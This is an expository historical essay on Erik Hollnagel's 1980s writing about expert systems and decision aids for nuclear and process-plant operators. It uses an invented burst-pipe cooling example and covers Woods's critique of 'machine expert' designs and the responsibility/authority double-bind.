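# Erik Hollnagel on expert systems and decision support for process operators in the 1980s

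## Operators, expert systems and the two books Hollnagel edited

Erik Hollnagel, born in Copenhagen in 1941, is a psychologist who spent much of the 1980s studying the people who run nuclear reactors and similar plants. In that decade engineers began planning to bring artificial intelligence into the control room, mostly as expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from rules and facts taken from human specialists. Hollnagel wrote about what such programs would need to be useful to an operator. He also edited two books on the subject, in 1986 and 1988, with Giuseppe Mancini, who worked on models of operators in accidents, and David Woods, an American psychologist then improving control-room equipment at Westinghouse. The books include a debate about whether a machine should give operators an answer or help them reason towards one, and several of the best-known papers in that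 debate are by people other than Hollnagel.

### From running the plant to supervising it

Process control means running a continuous industrial process, such as the one in a reactor or chemical plant, from a control room. Operators originally did this manually, watching a gauge and turning a valve until the gauge showed the right value. By the 1980s automatic controllers did most of this work, and the operator's job had become supervisory control, which meant monitoring, planning and handling faults.

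Thomas Sheridan (1984), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the arrangement in a report for the US Navy, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. He placed a computer between the person and the process, which splits control into two loops. In the inner loop, a computer reads the sensors and adjusts the machinery. In the outer loop, the person uses a second computer to plan the work, command the automation, watch it carry out the commands, notice when it has failed or finished, step in during emergencies (the only one of these tasks much like the old manual job), and learn from the experience.

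Rasmussen (1986) wrote in *A Framework for Cognitive Task Analysis in Systems Design* that automation removes people from routine tasks and leaves them with disturbances and critical diagnoses. *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems* (ed. Goodstein, 1985), the final report of a Nordic research project, gives a similar account, in which staff must cope with whatever the designers structured badly and with events that nobody foresaw. Operators who seldom touch the controls may also lose their feel for how the plant behaves, and so respond less well to unfamiliar events. But the Nordic researchers thought that poor information was often the worse handicap. Most control rooms still gave every sensor its own indicator and left the operator to work out what the indicators meant together.

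### How a rule-based expert system works

Expert systems were meant to share this work of interpretation with the operator. Sheridan described a computer-based decision aid as a system that answers questions and gives advice, with a model of the process inside it. The model often consists of if-then statements, known as production rules. The first such programs dealt with medical diagnosis, geological prospecting and configuring computer systems, where a user could take some time over the answer. By 1984, Sheridan noted, there were plans to use them in nuclear power plants and against gas-well blowouts, where time is short and lives and capital are at risk.

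A small invented example shows the mechanism. A pump draws cooling water from a tank and pushes it along a pipe, past a flow meter, to a reactor vessel. An engineer who knows the circuit has supplied three rules:

- Rule 1: IF the flow is low AND the pressure at the pump outlet is low, THEN the pump is not delivering.
- Rule 2: IF the pump is not delivering AND its motor is running AND the tank level is low, THEN the pump is drawing air.
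- Rule 3: IF the pump is drawing air, THEN advise a switch to the reserve tank.

An alarm sounds, and the operator types in four readings. The flow is 40 litres a second (normally 100), the outlet pressure is 1.5 bar (normally 6), the motor is running, and the tank is 8 per cent full. The program converts the numbers into the terms the rules use, applying limits that the engineer also supplied. A flow under 60, for example, counts as low. Then it searches for a rule whose conditions all hold. At first only Rule 1 qualifies, so the program adds "the pump is not delivering" to its facts. That fact completes the conditions of Rule 2, whose conclusion triggers Rule 3, and the advice to switch tanks appears on the screen.

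If the operator asks why, the program prints the same chain in reverse, back to the readings. It recommends the reserve tank because the pump is drawing air (Rule 3), and it inferred that the pump is drawing air because the pump is not delivering, the motor is running and the tank is low (Rule 2). This printout, called the rule trace, serves as the program's explanation. It accurately records the steps, and the operator can check every reading in it against the gauges.

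Suppose, however, that the pipe has burst between the pump and the flow meter. Little water reaches the meter, the outlet pressure has collapsed, the motor is still running, and the tank is nearly empty because its water has escaped. Every condition still holds, so the trace is identical, and an operator who takes the advice will pump the reserve supply out through the break. The engineer never wrote a rule for a burst pipe, and a trace can show only the rules that fired. A working system would have many more rules, probably including one for this fault, but the engineer would still have had to think of each fault beforehand.

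### Hollnagel's posts in the 1980s

Hollnagel's first listed job, in the career summary published by the PreAccident Investigation Podcast (2018), is as a computer programmer in Copenhagen from 1962 to 1968. He taught psychology at Aarhus from 1971 and in 1978 moved to Risø, the Danish national laboratory, as a research fellow in its electronics department. There Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, tried to bring together the ways of observing, recording and analysing how people perform in real or simulated nuclear settings. In a more philosophical paper on control, Hollnagel and Morten Lind defined the control problem in the same terms whether the decision-maker was a human operator, a computer or both together. This idea is close to the "joint cognitive system" of Hollnagel's later work with Woods, in which the person and machine are judged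 by their combined performance.

From 1982 to 1985 Hollnagel headed research on man-machine interaction at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway, part of the Institute for Energy Technology. Halden took part in a Nordic programme on human factors in nuclear safety, which ran from 1981 to 1985 and took researchers in four countries about 40 person-years. Goodstein names Hollnagel among the Halden participants in two of the programme's projects, one on computer-aided operation and one on how to test it.

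The Danish and Norwegian teams shared a small simulator of a plant resembling a pressurised-water reactor, into which they could introduce faults. In one study, people had to identify the state of the plant from displays of its mass and energy flows instead of the diagram of pumps and pipes found in an ordinary control room. With training and practice, they could learn to find and use this kind of information. Goodstein distinguished the facility from a full-scope training simulator, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show how useful the displays would be in a real control room. The role of expert systems was among the topics to be studied next.

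In 1985, these researchers had expert systems for operators on their agenda but had not yet tested one. Hollnagel was unenthusiastic about the early attempts. In *Inductive and Deductive Approaches to Modelling of Human Decision Making* (1984), written at Halden, he called them useful "less by their success than by showing how little is still known" about the psychology of decisions.

He left Halden in 1985. According to the career summary, he was an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen in 1985–86 and worked at Computer Resources International, also in Copenhagen, from 1985 to 1993, first as a senior researcher. Both books came out after he left Halden, although he did much of the preparation for the first while he was there.

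### San Miniato and the 1986 book

That first book originated in a workshop on human error that NATO held in September 1983 at the Rockefeller centre in Bellagio, Italy. The workshop was formally called the second Conference on the Nature and Source of Human Error, and its own book, *Human error cause, prediction, and reduction* (Moray and Senders, 1991), appeared eight years later. The discussion there included even the extreme view that error does not exist as something observable.

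Hollnagel, Mancini and Woods were all at Bellagio. They write in the preface to *Intelligent decision support in process environments* (1986) that they wanted to understand human decision making in especially demanding work, with the control of complex industrial processes as the main example. They undertook to organise a meeting where the different disciplines could work on this problem together, and in their first discussions they chose intelligent decision aids as the meeting's topic.

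Four others formed the programme committee. Jens Rasmussen was Hollnagel's former co-author at Risø, and James Reason was a British psychologist who studied error. Giuseppe Volta contributed a chapter on time and decision. Don Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had been a consultant on nuclear control-room operators from 1981 to 1984. He lists himself in his *Curriculum Vitae* as faculty at both the Bellagio and the San Miniato meetings.

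The result was a NATO Advanced Study Institute, a teaching and research meeting held at San Miniato in Italy from 16 to 27 September 1985. Springer published the proceedings in June 1986. They have 525 pages and 33 papers, including a closing piece called "Afterthoughts" and reports from four panels on decision theory, systems engineering, cognitive engineering and artificial intelligence.

The chapter titles show more clearly who took part. Decision theorists wrote on models of uncertainty and imprecision, and on how to use weak information when a choice is risky. "Does the Expert Know?" examines how reliable experts' predictions and confidence ratings are, which matters to anyone building a program from an expert's rules. Two other chapters deal with getting knowledge from experts. Engineers wrote on automated fault diagnosis and on the architecture of systems in which people and machines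 decide together, and another chapter models decisions in air combat. Only one title mentions an expert-system approach to process environments. The meeting was at least as much about human judgement as about software, which fits the organisers' original question.

Hollnagel's own chapter is probably "Cognitive System Performance Analysis", though the Japanese library catalogue CiNii lists the chapter titles without authors. The editors described the book as a snapshot of thinking about man-machine systems in 1985. The volume continued a series of NATO meetings that had begun in 1976.

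### The 1987 double issue and the 1988 book

The second book began as a 1987 double issue of the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* (volume 27, numbers 5 and 6), which the three editors introduced. According to dblp's contents list for the volume, the issue has sixteen papers in three groups, each closing with a commentary by one of the editors.

Woods commented on the first group, which is about people using aids. Reason opens it by asking whether cognitive aids are prostheses or tools. Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods follow with "Human Interaction with an 'Intelligent' Machine", which at 47 pages is the longest paper in the issue. Bonnie Muir's paper is on trust between humans and machines. The group also includes papers by Véronique De Keyser on visual displays, by Guy Boy on operator assistant systems, and by Antonio Rizzo and colleagues on how people detect their own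 errors. Much of the later dispute over "machine experts" goes back to these papers. The term refers to expert systems designed to give the user a finished solution to accept or reject.

Mancini took the second group, on accidents and on models of the people who deal with them. Willem Wagenaar and Jop Groeneweg wrote on accidents at sea, and Neville Moray, one of the editors of the Bellagio book, wrote on mental models and intelligent aids. The third group, with Hollnagel's commentary, is the most technical. Its papers cover the reasoning inside the machine: how to combine shallow and deep knowledge in a program that monitors a process on line, how to generate explanations for novel events, and whether to use Bayesian probability or another numerical method for uncertainty.

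A year later Academic Press published Hollnagel, Mancini and Woods (1988), *Cognitive engineering in complex dynamic worlds*, in its Computers and People series. Its title matches that of Woods's commentary in the double issue except for one "and", and Muir's paper appears in both publications. The issue has 293 pages and the book 308, a difference that front matter and an index would explain. The book most likely reprints the whole issue, though a paper could have been dropped or replaced despite the similar page counts. A reviewer in the *SIGART Bulletin*, a periodical on artificial intelligence, recommended the book to anyone planning to build an expert system.

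Hollnagel wrote little of this second collection himself. He contributed a 14-page paper, "Information and Reasoning in Intelligent Decision Support Systems", and a nine-page commentary, "Issues in Knowledge-Based Decision Support", and co-wrote the three-page introduction. His other writing on the subject appeared in various issues of the same journal. The bibliography *Author: Erik Hollnagel* lists "What We Do Not Know about Man-Machine Systems" (1983), written alone, and two papers with Woods, "Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles" (1983) and "Mapping Cognitive Demands in Complex Problem-Solving Worlds" (1987), the second with Woods as first author. Reason's question about prostheses, the experiment by Roth and her colleagues and Muir's account of trust reached many readers in a volume with Hollnagel's name first on the cover, but he only edited these papers.

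## Hollnagel's case: supporting an operator requires a model of how operators decide

The program in the burst-pipe example contained rules about pumps and tanks but none about the operator who had to act on its advice. Hollnagel's main argument about decision support starts from this kind of omission. He argued that designing a machine to support operators required an adequate model of how they make decisions, and that no such model existed. He developed this argument in three papers, one with Morten Lind in 1982, one with David Woods in 1983 and one alone in 1984.

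### Describing the person and the machine in the same terms

In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods proposed describing operators and their equipment as a single system, by its cognitive functions. According to the abstract, earlier researchers had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level and had treated the system as a mechanism they could take apart. Hollnagel and Woods's basic unit was the cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge of itself and its environment to plan and change its actions.

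The psychologist John Flach, in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, quotes Hollnagel and Woods's fuller definition of a cognitive system. Such a system pursues goals, manipulates symbols, uses rough practical knowledge of the world and can view a problem in more than one way. Both its concepts and incoming data guide it. People obviously qualify, machines do "potentially if not actually", and the person and machine together definitely do. Flach also cites a 2017 remark by Hollnagel that the name "cognitive systems engineering" can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. Hollnagel and Woods meant the second, and they included the joint system of person and machine.

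Woods (1985) argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that anyone who gives an operator a computer aid is designing a joint cognitive system, whether they realise it or not, and should aim for a pair that performs better than either member could alone.

*Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* (Hollnagel and Lind, 1982) gives clearer reasons for putting both members on the same footing. It used "model" for a person's knowledge of a machine and "image" for the assumptions about a person that a machine embodies. Even simple objects have an image. A guitar embodies the physical assumption that its player is right-handed and has five fingers on each hand. A traffic light embodies the functional assumption that people can tell the colours apart and follow a rule. Hollnagel and Lind thought that complex processes needed machines with a third kind of image, in which the user is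 a cognitive system. Few machines, if any, had one. The burst-pipe program has a functional image, like the traffic light's. It presupposes a user who can read gauges and follow advice, but it has no representation of what that user suspects or is trying to achieve.

Hollnagel and Lind defend the third kind of image by arguing that describing the operator as a sort of machine, with certain limits of perception and movement, contradicts the reason for having an operator. If that description were complete, the designer could automate the operator's whole job, but plants keep operators because nobody can predict every malfunction. This proves a little less than they wanted, because a designer can use a mechanical description to lay out a control panel without believing that it is complete. Still, a description that omits how people handle unforeseen events omits the main thing operators are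 there to do.

Hollnagel and Lind also argued that any controller, human or machine, needs a model of its environment because it cannot predict or plan without one. An advisory program's environment includes the operator, so the program needs a model of the operator. They cited a 1976 mathematical proof that good controllers have such models, but that proof concerns linear regulators and the signals that disturb them, and it lends little support to a conclusion about people. Their argument therefore depends on the informal point about prediction.

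The "self-reference" of the title is a further requirement. A thermostat adapts to the temperature by rules it cannot change, and it has no representation of itself. Hollnagel and Lind wanted control systems that use other systems' reactions to adjust their own pattern of activity. If an operator had ignored the last three recommendations from an advisory program of this kind, the program would have to treat its own advice as a possible cause. Hollnagel and Lind offered no design for such a system and said they mainly hoped to make others aware of the problem.

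### One burst pipe, two models of a decision

In the 1984 paper, Hollnagel considered what such a machine would need to represent. He used the word "decision" only for conscious decisions. In his terms, an operator who recognises a familiar situation and applies the usual rule makes a choice, and only an unfamiliar situation calls for a decision. He then compared two models of how people make decisions.

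One was Rasmussen's step-ladder model. Hollnagel called it inductive because it came from data, including recordings of people thinking aloud and observations of fault diagnosis. It has eight steps, which an operator facing the burst pipe might go through as follows:

1. Activation: the low-flow alarm sounds, and the operator realises that something needs attention.
2. Observation: the operator reads the flow, the pressure, the motor and the tank level, and also notices that the drain under the pipe is filling with water.
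3. Identification: the operator names the state of the plant, which is that the pipe has burst.
4. Evaluation: the operator weighs the alternatives against the criteria that matter, and puts cooling the reactor ahead of keeping up production.
5. Interpretation: the operator considers the consequences. The reserve tank would drain through the break, while a second cooling circuit would not.
6. Definition of task: the operator settles what to change, which is to bring in the second circuit and shut off the broken pipe.
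7. Formulation of procedure: the operator plans the order of actions, starting the second pump, confirming its flow and then closing the valves on the broken pipe.
8. Execution: the operator carries out the plan.

Hollnagel counted four separate decisions that an operator makes, about the goal, the target state, the task and the procedure, with fewer options left after each. Experienced operators can skip steps, perhaps going straight from the readings to a procedure they know. Rasmussen's model allows for these shortcuts, so Hollnagel thought it could describe experts as well as novices.

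The other model was Hollnagel's own summary of what formal theories of decision have in common. He called it deductive because its steps follow from what the word "decision" implies. A person must realise that a decision is needed (activation), determine the alternatives (identification), assign a value to each (evaluation), relate them to one another (comparison), select one (decision) and carry it out (execution).

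In the burst pipe example, the operator's alternatives might be the reserve tank and the second circuit. Hollnagel left open how people assign the values, but a common rule is to compare expected costs. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the pump is drawing air and a 30 per cent chance that the pipe has burst. Using the reserve tank costs 1 unit if the pump is drawing air and 100 if the pipe has burst, while starting the second circuit costs 10 in either case. The expected cost of the reserve tank is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7, compared with 10 for the second circuit, so the operator is right to start the second circuit.

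If the operator doesn't consider a burst pipe, however, the costs are 1 and 10, and the same rule selects the reserve tank. The arithmetic is correct both times, but in the second case the operator has already misunderstood what happened to the plant.

Hollnagel criticized decision theorists for adopting from economics the assumption that a person making a decision already knows the situation and the goal. During a disturbance, an operator may know only that something has to be done. He thought the perfectly rational agent of economics would quite likely be "a disaster" in charge of a control room, and so would Herbert Simon's more realistic agent, whose rationality has limits.

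### Why he rejected both

Hollnagel considered the step-ladder model the better of the two in its own domain because it had some basis in observation. But he also found it inadequate, for two reasons.

The first is that a researcher needs a prior idea of what a decision consists of in order to observe someone making one. Hollnagel thought that this idea came from philosophy, fiction, introspection and scraps of decision theory that had passed into common sense, and that the deductive model came from the same mixture. The broad resemblance between the two models is therefore poor evidence that either is right. This warning is fair, but it applies to any empirical model, including any replacement for Rasmussen's. It shows that the step-ladder model could be wrong but does not identify an error in it.

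His other reason is that both models divide the operator's thinking into separate information-processing steps, as an engineer would describe a machine. Hollnagel thought that this view had dominated the field, including cognitive psychology, and that its limits were becoming clear in real work.

Hollnagel asked for a model that was both causal and intentional. He used "causal" to mean that events in the decision follow consistently from earlier events, and that the decision maker also reasons in terms of causes, though the decision maker need not be rational. "Intentional" meant that decisions serve to bring about an intended state of the world. The operator starts the second circuit because the drain is filling and in order to keep the reactor cool. A designer who knew only one of these facts would find it hard to say what information the operator needs next.

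According to Hollnagel, the step-ladder model implied only intention, because it works forward to a goal, and the deductive model implied only causality, because it works down from principles. This pairing, which he discussed in a couple of sentences, isn't obviously right, because comparing alternatives by their value seems at least as goal-directed as any step in the step-ladder model.

Hollnagel called the model he wanted "cybernetic" because it would deal with how decision making is controlled. It would keep the basic functions of the other two models and add the internal and external influences that direct them. Suppose the operator starts the second pump and its flow doesn't rise. The operator can wait, check the valve or doubt the diagnosis, and the list of eight steps can't be used to predict which. Control also comes from outside the operator. A program that requires four readings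 before it will answer directs the operator's attention until they are supplied. Hollnagel wrote of "reciprocal control achieved through communication", meaning that the person and the machine each steer the other.

Conventional models omitted all of this, and Hollnagel thought this was probably the main reason expert systems dealt with reasoning and not with decision making. The burst-pipe program reasons correctly from its rules, but the operator must also decide whether to believe the result, what to check first and how long to wait. Without adequate models of decision making, he concluded, it is "next to impossible" to design any machine, expert system or not, that can support the operator.

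### How strong is the conclusion?

Rasmussen made a more cautious version of the claim in 1986, in a passage that Flach also quotes. He wrote that a designer must somehow predict which strategy an operator will choose. If the prediction is right, the person and the computer may work together very effectively, but if it is wrong, the operator may be worse off than with the old equipment. This version explains how an aid can do harm, and an experiment could test it.

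The Nordic project in which Hollnagel took part counts against the stronger version of his case. According to Goodstein, the researchers started from the plant's control needs and derived a sequence of decision tasks: detection, identification, evaluation, choice of goal, planning, execution and monitoring. Designers would then divide these tasks between the operators and the computer. The sequence is close to the step-ladder model that Hollnagel found inadequate, yet people in experiments learned to use the project's displays of mass and energy flows.

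Such displays depend more on a good model of the plant than on a model of the operator. Hollnagel and Lind had explained the idea with a mechanical watch, which a person can describe as moving parts, as functions such as the wheel train and the escapement, or as a device for keeping time. Someone repairing the watch needs more than one of these descriptions. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) went further in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*. They wanted designers to share their own conceptual models and computing resources with operators, instead of trying to plan every response in advance.

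So "next to impossible" is too strong for displays, which an operator can consult in any order and for any purpose. The claim is more plausible for programs that give advice, because their designers must decide when the advice appears, what it covers and what the operator has to do to get it.

### Studying operators and evaluating aids

Designers who need a model of operators also need a method for building one. Hollnagel's chapter "Cognitive System Performance Analysis", in the 1986 book, is part of his work on such a method. Sanderson (2017) traces the history of this work in *Understanding Cognitive Work*. It began with the 1981 report by Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, who had to make sense of event reports, interviews and simulator recordings after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Hollnagel told Sanderson that they had meant the method as a practical tool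 for engineers, not a formal model for academics.

An analyst first puts the raw records of an event on a single timeline, then redescribes the timeline in general terms, such as "looked for a cause" or "tested it against one reading". The analyst next compares many cases from the same setting, and finally removes every reference to that setting. The result describes what operators can do in a whole class of situations. The 1981 work calls it a competence description.

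The 1981 report named performance prediction as a use for the competence description but did not develop the idea. Sanderson finds a fuller account in a 1985 discussion by Hollnagel, and lists the 1986 chapter among the places where a version of the diagram appeared. A designer starts from the competence description, predicts how people will perform with a new tool, and then has them try it. This partly answers Hollnagel's worry about observation. An analyst's assumptions still shape the description, but trying the tool can show that a prediction based on it is wrong.

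Many developers of expert systems aimed for a machine that was "usually" correct, meaning correct more often than the expected practitioners working alone. Woods reports in a footnote that Hollnagel's 1986 chapter also examined what this aim implies for evaluating decision aids. The footnote doesn't give his findings, but an example shows why testing the program alone can't establish how well operators will perform with it. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases and operators alone in 80. Working with the program, the operators correct 5 of its 10 mistakes but wrongly overrule 10 of its good answers. Together they get 85 right, which is better than the operators alone but worse than the program alone.

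The abstract of Hollnagel (1987), in *Failure Analysis of Information Systems*, similarly describes an expert system both as something that can help people prevent and diagnose failures and as an information system that may itself fail. The burst-pipe program fits both descriptions, since it is the operator's diagnostic tool and it gives the wrong diagnosis.

### The missing model

One objection is that Hollnagel only sketched the kind of model he demanded. The 1984 paper has diagrams of the two models he rejected but none of the cybernetic one. He also didn't define "adequate", which makes his conclusion hard to refute. If an aid works, a defender can always reply that its designers must have had an adequate model.

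Hollnagel went on to publish a model in 1993. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, by Stanton and colleagues, describes it as one in which the operator's behaviour depends on the context and not on a fixed sequence of steps. By then Hollnagel was arguing that models like the step-ladder could not explain how flexible and varied operators are, or account for an environment that changes while they work. His 1984 sketch thus led to a model that other researchers could try to test, and that designers later used as the basis for a proposed support system for airline operations.

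But this reply has a drawback. In 1984 Hollnagel expected that the cybernetic model would probably not differ radically from the existing ones, but by 1993 he considered step-by-step models redundant. Anyone who built an aid from his 1984 description would have started with functions that he later stopped treating as a sequence.

Later work changed the goal again. The abstract of *The Human in Control* criticises researchers for modelling what people in joint cognitive systems should do and then counting every departure from the model as a failure. That may be reasonable when designers can specify a system completely, but they cannot do so for most systems that combine people and technology.

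### Systems that learn from data

Large language models pose a different problem for the argument. They advise people in many kinds of work, although their developers never wrote down how those people make decisions. They learn from large amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers. If their advice helps, a designer can apparently do without the model of decision-making that Hollnagel required.

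The 1982 paper contains a possible reply. Hollnagel and Lind noted that designers usually build in a machine's image of its operator, but that the machine could in principle develop this image itself. A system trained on human writing and human ratings may well have learned a good deal about its users, in a form that nobody can read as a list of steps. But if every useful adviser counts as having a hidden model of its users, Hollnagel's claim can never be wrong, so it matters what the system has learned. Ratings of answers are evidence of what people like to read, and they contain little about how a reactor operator divides attention early in an emergency.

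Giving a correct answer is different from supporting a decision. A learned system might recognise the burst pipe from the readings without a rule written for it or a model of the operator. This weakens one of Hollnagel and Lind's premises, that some of the work must stay with people because designers cannot predict every malfunction. A system that generalises from examples depends less on such predictions. But as long as a person has the final say, that person may believe a different diagnosis even when the system's is correct, and must judge whether to trust the system this time.

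A designer could also replace the model with trial and error, repeatedly changing the aid and measuring how well people perform with it. This may be enough for everyday tasks, which provide plenty of trials. But serious plant disturbances are rare, and simulators can reproduce only the ones that somebody has thought of. Hollnagel's requirement is hardest to avoid for unforeseen emergencies, because the designer cannot observe how operators would use the aid in one and has to predict it.

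## Should the machine give the answer or help the operator find it?

By the mid-1980s several expert systems were useful without the model of their users that Hollnagel thought necessary. Their developers could reply that an operator who gets a good enough answer needs no other support. But David Woods thought that a machine could give good answers without being a good decision aid.

### What the builders had achieved

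The best-known machine expert was MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford that asked a doctor about a patient's infection and recommended antibiotics. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared its choices for ten cases of meningitis with those of nine human prescribers. Eight specialists judged the choices without knowing which came from the program. They gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65 per cent, comparable to the ratings that infectious-disease experts received. A later version of the article, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, explains that the team concealed the source because an earlier study had not, which left room for bias. The specialists in that earlier study had also disagreed about the best treatment, so on problems like these even an expert's choice will not satisfy every other expert.

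Developers also had a practical reason to build such programs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that the people with the most useful knowledge are usually the ones their employers can least spare. A program can make some of that knowledge available to everyone else. At the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, a program called R1 checked customers' orders, added missing parts and drew the layout of the 90 or so components in a typical machine. It grew from about 750 rules to 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years to develop. By 1986 it was configuring over 97 per cent of orders for one family of computers, more quickly and accurately than before. Nor does a machine that gives answers have to make its users' jobs worse. The company's technical editors were reportedly happier, because R1 did the repetitive work and left them the interesting problems.

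Consistency would be valuable in a control room too. A program applies the same rules every time, while an operator in an emergency may forget a check or keep to a first diagnosis that the evidence no longer supports.

But Bobrow and colleagues recommended expert systems only for tasks that are "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare", and preferably ones that take an expert an hour or two. Developers need experts who have solved the problem many times and a good supply of past cases. A problem that arises every six months will not provide these. They also advised against problems that have complex causes and timing or require an understanding of people's intentions. MYCIN associated symptoms with diseases but had no model of how a disease produces symptoms. Programs of this type often included no statement of where their knowledge stopped applying, and the burst-pipe program has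 the same fault. By these standards, a serious reactor accident is a poor subject for an expert system.

### Woods's computer consultant

Woods based his 1985 argument on an imaginary program and left readers to judge how closely real ones resembled it. He returned to the subject in "Paradigms for Intelligent Decision Support", a chapter of *Intelligent decision support in process environments*. In a typical session with the imaginary program, the user starts it, answers its questions and receives a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of the solution, and then accepts or overrides the solution.

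When the machine gives the answer, the person collects data for it and filters out its bad answers. Woods wrote that designers were using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. He cited a 1983 proposal by Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber to make doctors more willing to accept a program's conclusions by letting them enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought doctors were more likely reluctant because they had too little part in the reasoning.

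Hollnagel was a little hard on the builders of expert systems here. In the Dipmeter Advisor, a program for interpreting measurements from oil wells, the user interface took up 42 per cent of the memory and the knowledge base 22 per cent. Analysts could scroll through the well data themselves, according to Bobrow and colleagues, so they did more than enter data and wait for an answer.

Woods's best-known objection concerns responsibility. The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the program, but in practice can only accept or reject a finished answer. Suppose an operator has doubts about switching to the reserve tank but cannot say what is wrong with the advice. If the operator ignores it and the reactor overheats, the managers will ask why the operator overruled the expert system. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. He expected some users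 to always reject the machine's output, perhaps finding grounds to call it unreliable, and others to let the machine decide. Doctors who refer a patient to a specialist usually avoid the problem, because the specialist takes over both the responsibility and the authority.

Woods cited earlier reports of the double-bind among users of conventional decision aids and in the automation of a steel mill. These reports make it a credible risk for expert systems, but they do not show how often it would occur. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) later had a separate section on the double-bind.

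Even an operator with real authority has to be able to recognise a bad answer. Woods described this task in terms of signal detection theory, which considers separately how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence they want before rejecting an answer. Operators who become more suspicious will catch more of the program's mistakes but also reject more good advice. To improve on both, they must get better at telling good advice from bad, and Woods wrote that researchers knew very little about what affects this ability.

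The program's confidence scores can mislead operators. An improved program might give a score of 0.7 to a pump drawing air and 0.3 to a burst pipe. If these are probabilities, an operator can multiply them by the costs of each mistake, as in the calculation that favoured the second cooling circuit. Woods pointed out that such scores usually only rank the faults. The 0.7 then means that the first fault is more likely than the second, by an unknown amount, and multiplying it by a cost produces a meaningless number.

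Operators also need to stay good at diagnosis to check the machine's diagnoses, but they lose practice when the machine does the diagnosing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had made a similar point about manual control. Automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned by running plants by hand, and later generations would not have that experience. Woods extended the worry to cognitive skills. Better explanations might help users keep these skills, but he had heard commercial developers object that a collection of rule traces could help a competitor build a similar program. Some also feared that users who learned too much about diagnosis would leave and compete with them.

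The difficulty is greatest when the machine gets stuck partway. Woods quoted an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits and sometimes leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put everything else where it did, so he or she has to think through the whole problem again. A reactor operator whose expert system had failed would be in the same position with much less time.

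An operator could guard against this by working out an answer independently and comparing it with the machine's. But then the two duplicate each other's work instead of contributing different knowledge, and the operator faces the same double-bind whenever they disagree. Woods concluded that a person and a machine expert together were unlikely to outperform the machine alone, and might do worse.

Hollnagel accepted automation in some cases. He wrote that a machine that decides by itself is a reasonable solution when the working environment is dangerous, and that a second problem-solver may be the right remedy for inconsistency or lapses of memory. He was more doubtful about fixation, in which people stop considering alternatives too early. A program that presents its own solution might broaden their search or narrow it further. The builders' argument from human weakness is therefore stronger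 for forgetting than for fixation.

### Helping without giving the answer

Woods took his idea of good advice partly from studies by Alty and Coombs of people consulting a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for particular facts and then announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the visitor had. In the better meetings, adviser and visitor shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods wanted computers to support the second kind of conversation and described several ways to do this.

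One is a critiquing system, in which the user proposes a plan and the program checks it for faults. Researchers had already built one that commented on a physician's plan for managing a patient. In the cooling example, the operator might enter a plan to open the reserve tank, and the program would reply that this works only if the pipe to the reactor is intact. The operator can then check the pipe, and still has their own plan if the program is wrong.

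Pride, one of the systems Bobrow and colleagues described, worked partly in this way. It helped Xerox engineers design the paths paper takes through copiers. If an engineer made one roller too narrow for its partner, Pride could suggest widening it or narrowing the other. When its suggestions failed, it asked the engineer for guidance. In one test it found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed a better design. Its developers made it an assistant because they expected it would always lack some design knowledge, a point on which they and Woods agreed.

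A critic still depends on what its designers foresaw. If nobody has given it the condition about an intact pipe, it will not flag the reserve tank, and the operator may take the lack of a warning as approval.

Woods also wanted advisers to answer questions such as what an action would do, what side effects it would have and what could prevent them. This requires a program that can calculate how the plant will behave. Before opening the reserve tank, the operator could ask what the flow should be a minute later. If the program predicts 100 litres a second and the meter still reads 40 then, the operator has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, even though the program's model does not include a burst pipe.

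He also suggested building the knowledge into a graphic display that shows the process in terms of the decision the operator has to make. Suppose the screen compares the water leaving the tank with the water reaching the reactor. If the tank is losing 100 litres a second and the meter at the reactor shows 40, then 60 are going somewhere else. A pump drawing air would not cause this difference, so the display distinguishes a leak from a pump fault, which the rules could not do. It works even for leaks that nobody listed beforehand, because it relies on the conservation of mass. The operator still has to notice the difference, trust the sensors and find the leak.

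Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed using expert systems to store the reasons behind a plant's design. An operator who is thinking of overriding an interlock, a device that blocks certain actions, needs to know why the designers installed it. Manuals seldom give the reason, which may survive only in the minutes of a project meeting or the memory of someone who has changed jobs. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that supplying this background left the roles of designer and operator fairly clear. The form of advice, instructions and orders, however, also shifts authority and responsibility. For example, a screen that recommends another tank, rather than only reporting a tank's level, takes over part of the operator's decision.

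### Prostheses and instruments

James Reason's 1987 paper posed the choice as one between prostheses and tools. A prosthesis makes up for something its user lacks, while a tool extends what a capable user can do. Choosing either word therefore involves judging the operator before the aid is designed.

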